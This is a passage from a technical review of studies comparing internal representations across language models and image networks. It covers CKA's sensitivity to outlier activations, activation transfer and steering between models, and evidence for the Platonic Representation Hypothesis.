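With s = 0.4, these are −0.2 and 0.16. A rotation can therefore get the direction partly right and still have a negative R². Murphy and Brostow set the length of each steering vector separately, so the length of the rotated vector did not matter in their test. They also had far more examples than Armstrong and colleagues, who fitted their maps on about 570 questions, fewer than the number of neurons in each layer.

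The choice of coordinates can reverse a conclusion. Murphy and Brostow compared language models with the self-supervised image networks DINOv2 and DINOv3, after adding a linear classifier to the image networks. Nearest-neighbour alignment was 0.215 in activations but 0.140 in J-space, below the 0.174 for the same image networks with randomised layers. The image networks seem to organise concepts somewhat as language models do, but they don't seem to organise the effects of changing those concepts in a similar way.

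### Very large activations

Language models often have a few activations that are far larger than the rest, and these can dominate CKA. Murphy and Brostow found that clipping the largest activations raised average CKA between model families from 0.76 to 0.88. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports a more extreme case, comparing the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 before and after training.

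| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

As measured by CKA, training made the models almost completely unalike. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few activation dimensions with huge values. If one neuron dominates each representation, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between those two neurons. A correlation of 0.12 gives a CKA of 0.014, however similar the other neurons are. CKA can also be misleadingly high if both dominant neurons respond to something trivial. In causal models, which read text from left to right, the first token alone made the averaged activations of almost any two words look identical, so Cárdenas Piepereit excluded that token.

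The high untrained score may have a different cause. The comparison used 24 pairs of words, so at most 48 inputs, in layers with hundreds of neurons. For unrelated random activations, ordinary CKA is then roughly

1 / √((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂))

where n is the number of inputs and d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of neurons. With 48 inputs and the 896 and 768 neurons of these two models, this is about 0.95. Two untrained networks can therefore score highly without having anything in common. Training removes this inflation if a few huge activations come to dominate. The corrected CKA used by Murphy and Brostow averages zero for unrelated representations.

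Nearest-neighbour alignment, which is less sensitive to extreme values, gave the expected order and was three to six times higher after training. But Cárdenas Piepereit chose it as the main measure after seeing the CKA results.

### Similarity, retrieval and causal effect

Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether representations were similar, then whether a map could identify the right activation in the receiver, and finally whether inserting the mapped activation changed the receiver's output. The models were three decoders that generate text from left to right (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. The map was a small nonlinear network, so the results do not directly show what a linear map could do.

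The retrieval test measured whether the source model's activation for a question, once mapped, was closest to the receiver's activation for the same question out of 20, where chance is 5%. For the causal test, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the mapped activation at the end of the neutral prompt "Answer:" and had the receiver generate 25 tokens. This counted as a success if the receiver's representation of its generated text was closest to the original question. As a control, the causal test was repeated with the activation for an unrelated question.

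| Source and receiver | Retrieval | Causal effect | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 into Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 into Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 into Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 into FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

CKA separated the pair that failed at retrieval, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, from the others. It was below 0.02 for that pair and between 0.16 and 0.42 among the decoders. Nearest-neighbour alignment did not separate them, because its range for the failed pair (0.18 to 0.30) overlaps with its range for the decoders (0.19 to 0.43). So CKA, which had seemed distorted, was the better predictor of retrieval failure here, though with only one failure this could be a coincidence.

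Neither similarity nor retrieval predicted the causal effect. Retrieval was as good for Mistral as for Phi-3, yet only Phi-3's output changed in the expected way. Even then, Phi-3 usually wrote about a related subject instead of answering the question. For the square of 9, for example, it wrote about the area of a triangle. This result falls well short of the standard that a mapped activation should have the same effect as the receiver's own.

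The one positive result is 7 successes in 30 trials (p = 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs). The trials were three attempts at each of 10 questions, but the test treats all 30 as independent. If the 7 successes came from three or four questions, the evidence would be much weaker.

The two failures are also hard to interpret. Cárdenas Piepereit did not insert Mistral's own activations for the same questions. If those also had no effect, the problem would be the place or method of insertion, not the map. Murphy and Brostow avoided this ambiguity by always including the receiver's own vector. Mistral also differed from Phi-3 in size and had no instruction training, and both models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits.

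### Forecasts over more pairs

Armstrong and colleagues tested R² as a forecast on 20 pairs, made up of five source models and four smaller receivers. They took questions that the source answered correctly and the receiver did not, and mixed the source's mapped activation into the receiver's:

h_new = (1 − α) h_receiver + α h_mapped

Then they counted how often the receiver's answer became correct. In the best setting for each pair, this happened for 14.0% to 50.0% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The correlation between R² and this correction rate was −0.07.

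This is weak evidence that R² is uninformative. Every pair's best R² was between about 0.62 and 0.68, so it barely varied. With 20 independent pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.50 to 0.38. The correction rates also have problems, because each is the highest of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, and an answer counted as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in it. Inserting unrelated activations would have shown how many corrections come from just disturbing the receiver.

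The easiest receiver to correct also depended on the task. Phi-3-mini had the highest correction rate on TruthfulQA, at 50.0%, but its best rate on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K was 23.7%, the lowest of the four. Llama-3.2-1B went from the lowest rate on TruthfulQA to near the top on GSM8K. The maps also did not work across tasks. One fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of −3.83 on GSM8K. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reasoning occupy separate parts of the representation. But they fitted these maps on only 200 questions, too few to determine the maps in most directions. The maps might therefore have failed on new material even if one linear map would suit both tasks.

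Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) tested CKA differently in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They compared ways of choosing which source layers to use for each receiver layer, over 42 ordered pairs of language models. The table gives recall at rank one, which is how often the mapped activation's closest match was the right one.

| Choice of source layers | Similar size | Larger into smaller | Smaller into larger |
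| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted by CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Same relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Learned from data | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

Matching by depth beat CKA in every group, as it did for the image transformers in the KLAS experiments. This may be partly because of how Sudakov and colleagues used CKA. They turned the scores into weights with a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the score. Without sharpening, a layer with a CKA of 0.9 gets only 1.6 times the weight of a layer with 0.4, so the result is close to an average of all layers. Taking the layer with the highest CKA might have worked better. The learned version, which includes a nonlinear step, was also the best at transferring a steering intervention and a probe that detects false statements.

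### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that models become more alike as they grow, whatever their design or type of data. Murphy and Brostow's results support part of this. In late layers, CKA in J-space rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

Their strongest test used 19 image classifiers trained without any text. They rotated a language model's vector for a word into each classifier, fitting the rotation only on other classes. This raised the score of the matching class in all 437 combinations of classifier and language model, and mapping in the reverse direction also worked. But the effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vector, and about two thirds of it was shared with closely related classes. The two kinds of model therefore represent concepts in a roughly similar arrangement, but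 are much less similar in the details.

Cárdenas Piepereit found that design affected the similarity between models more than the hypothesis might suggest. CKA was higher among the three decoders, which came from different companies, than between any of them and FLAN-T5, the only encoder. Nearest-neighbour alignment did not show this difference, and one encoder is too few to generalise from. The evidence for shared meaning was also weaker than for shared associations. Words that often occur together had similar representations in most of the models, but only Mistral represented synonyms alike at every layer tested. Models trained on similar text could share such associations simply because the same words appear together in their data. To test for this, Murphy and Brostow removed the similarities that word co-occurrence could predict, and CKA between their models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72.
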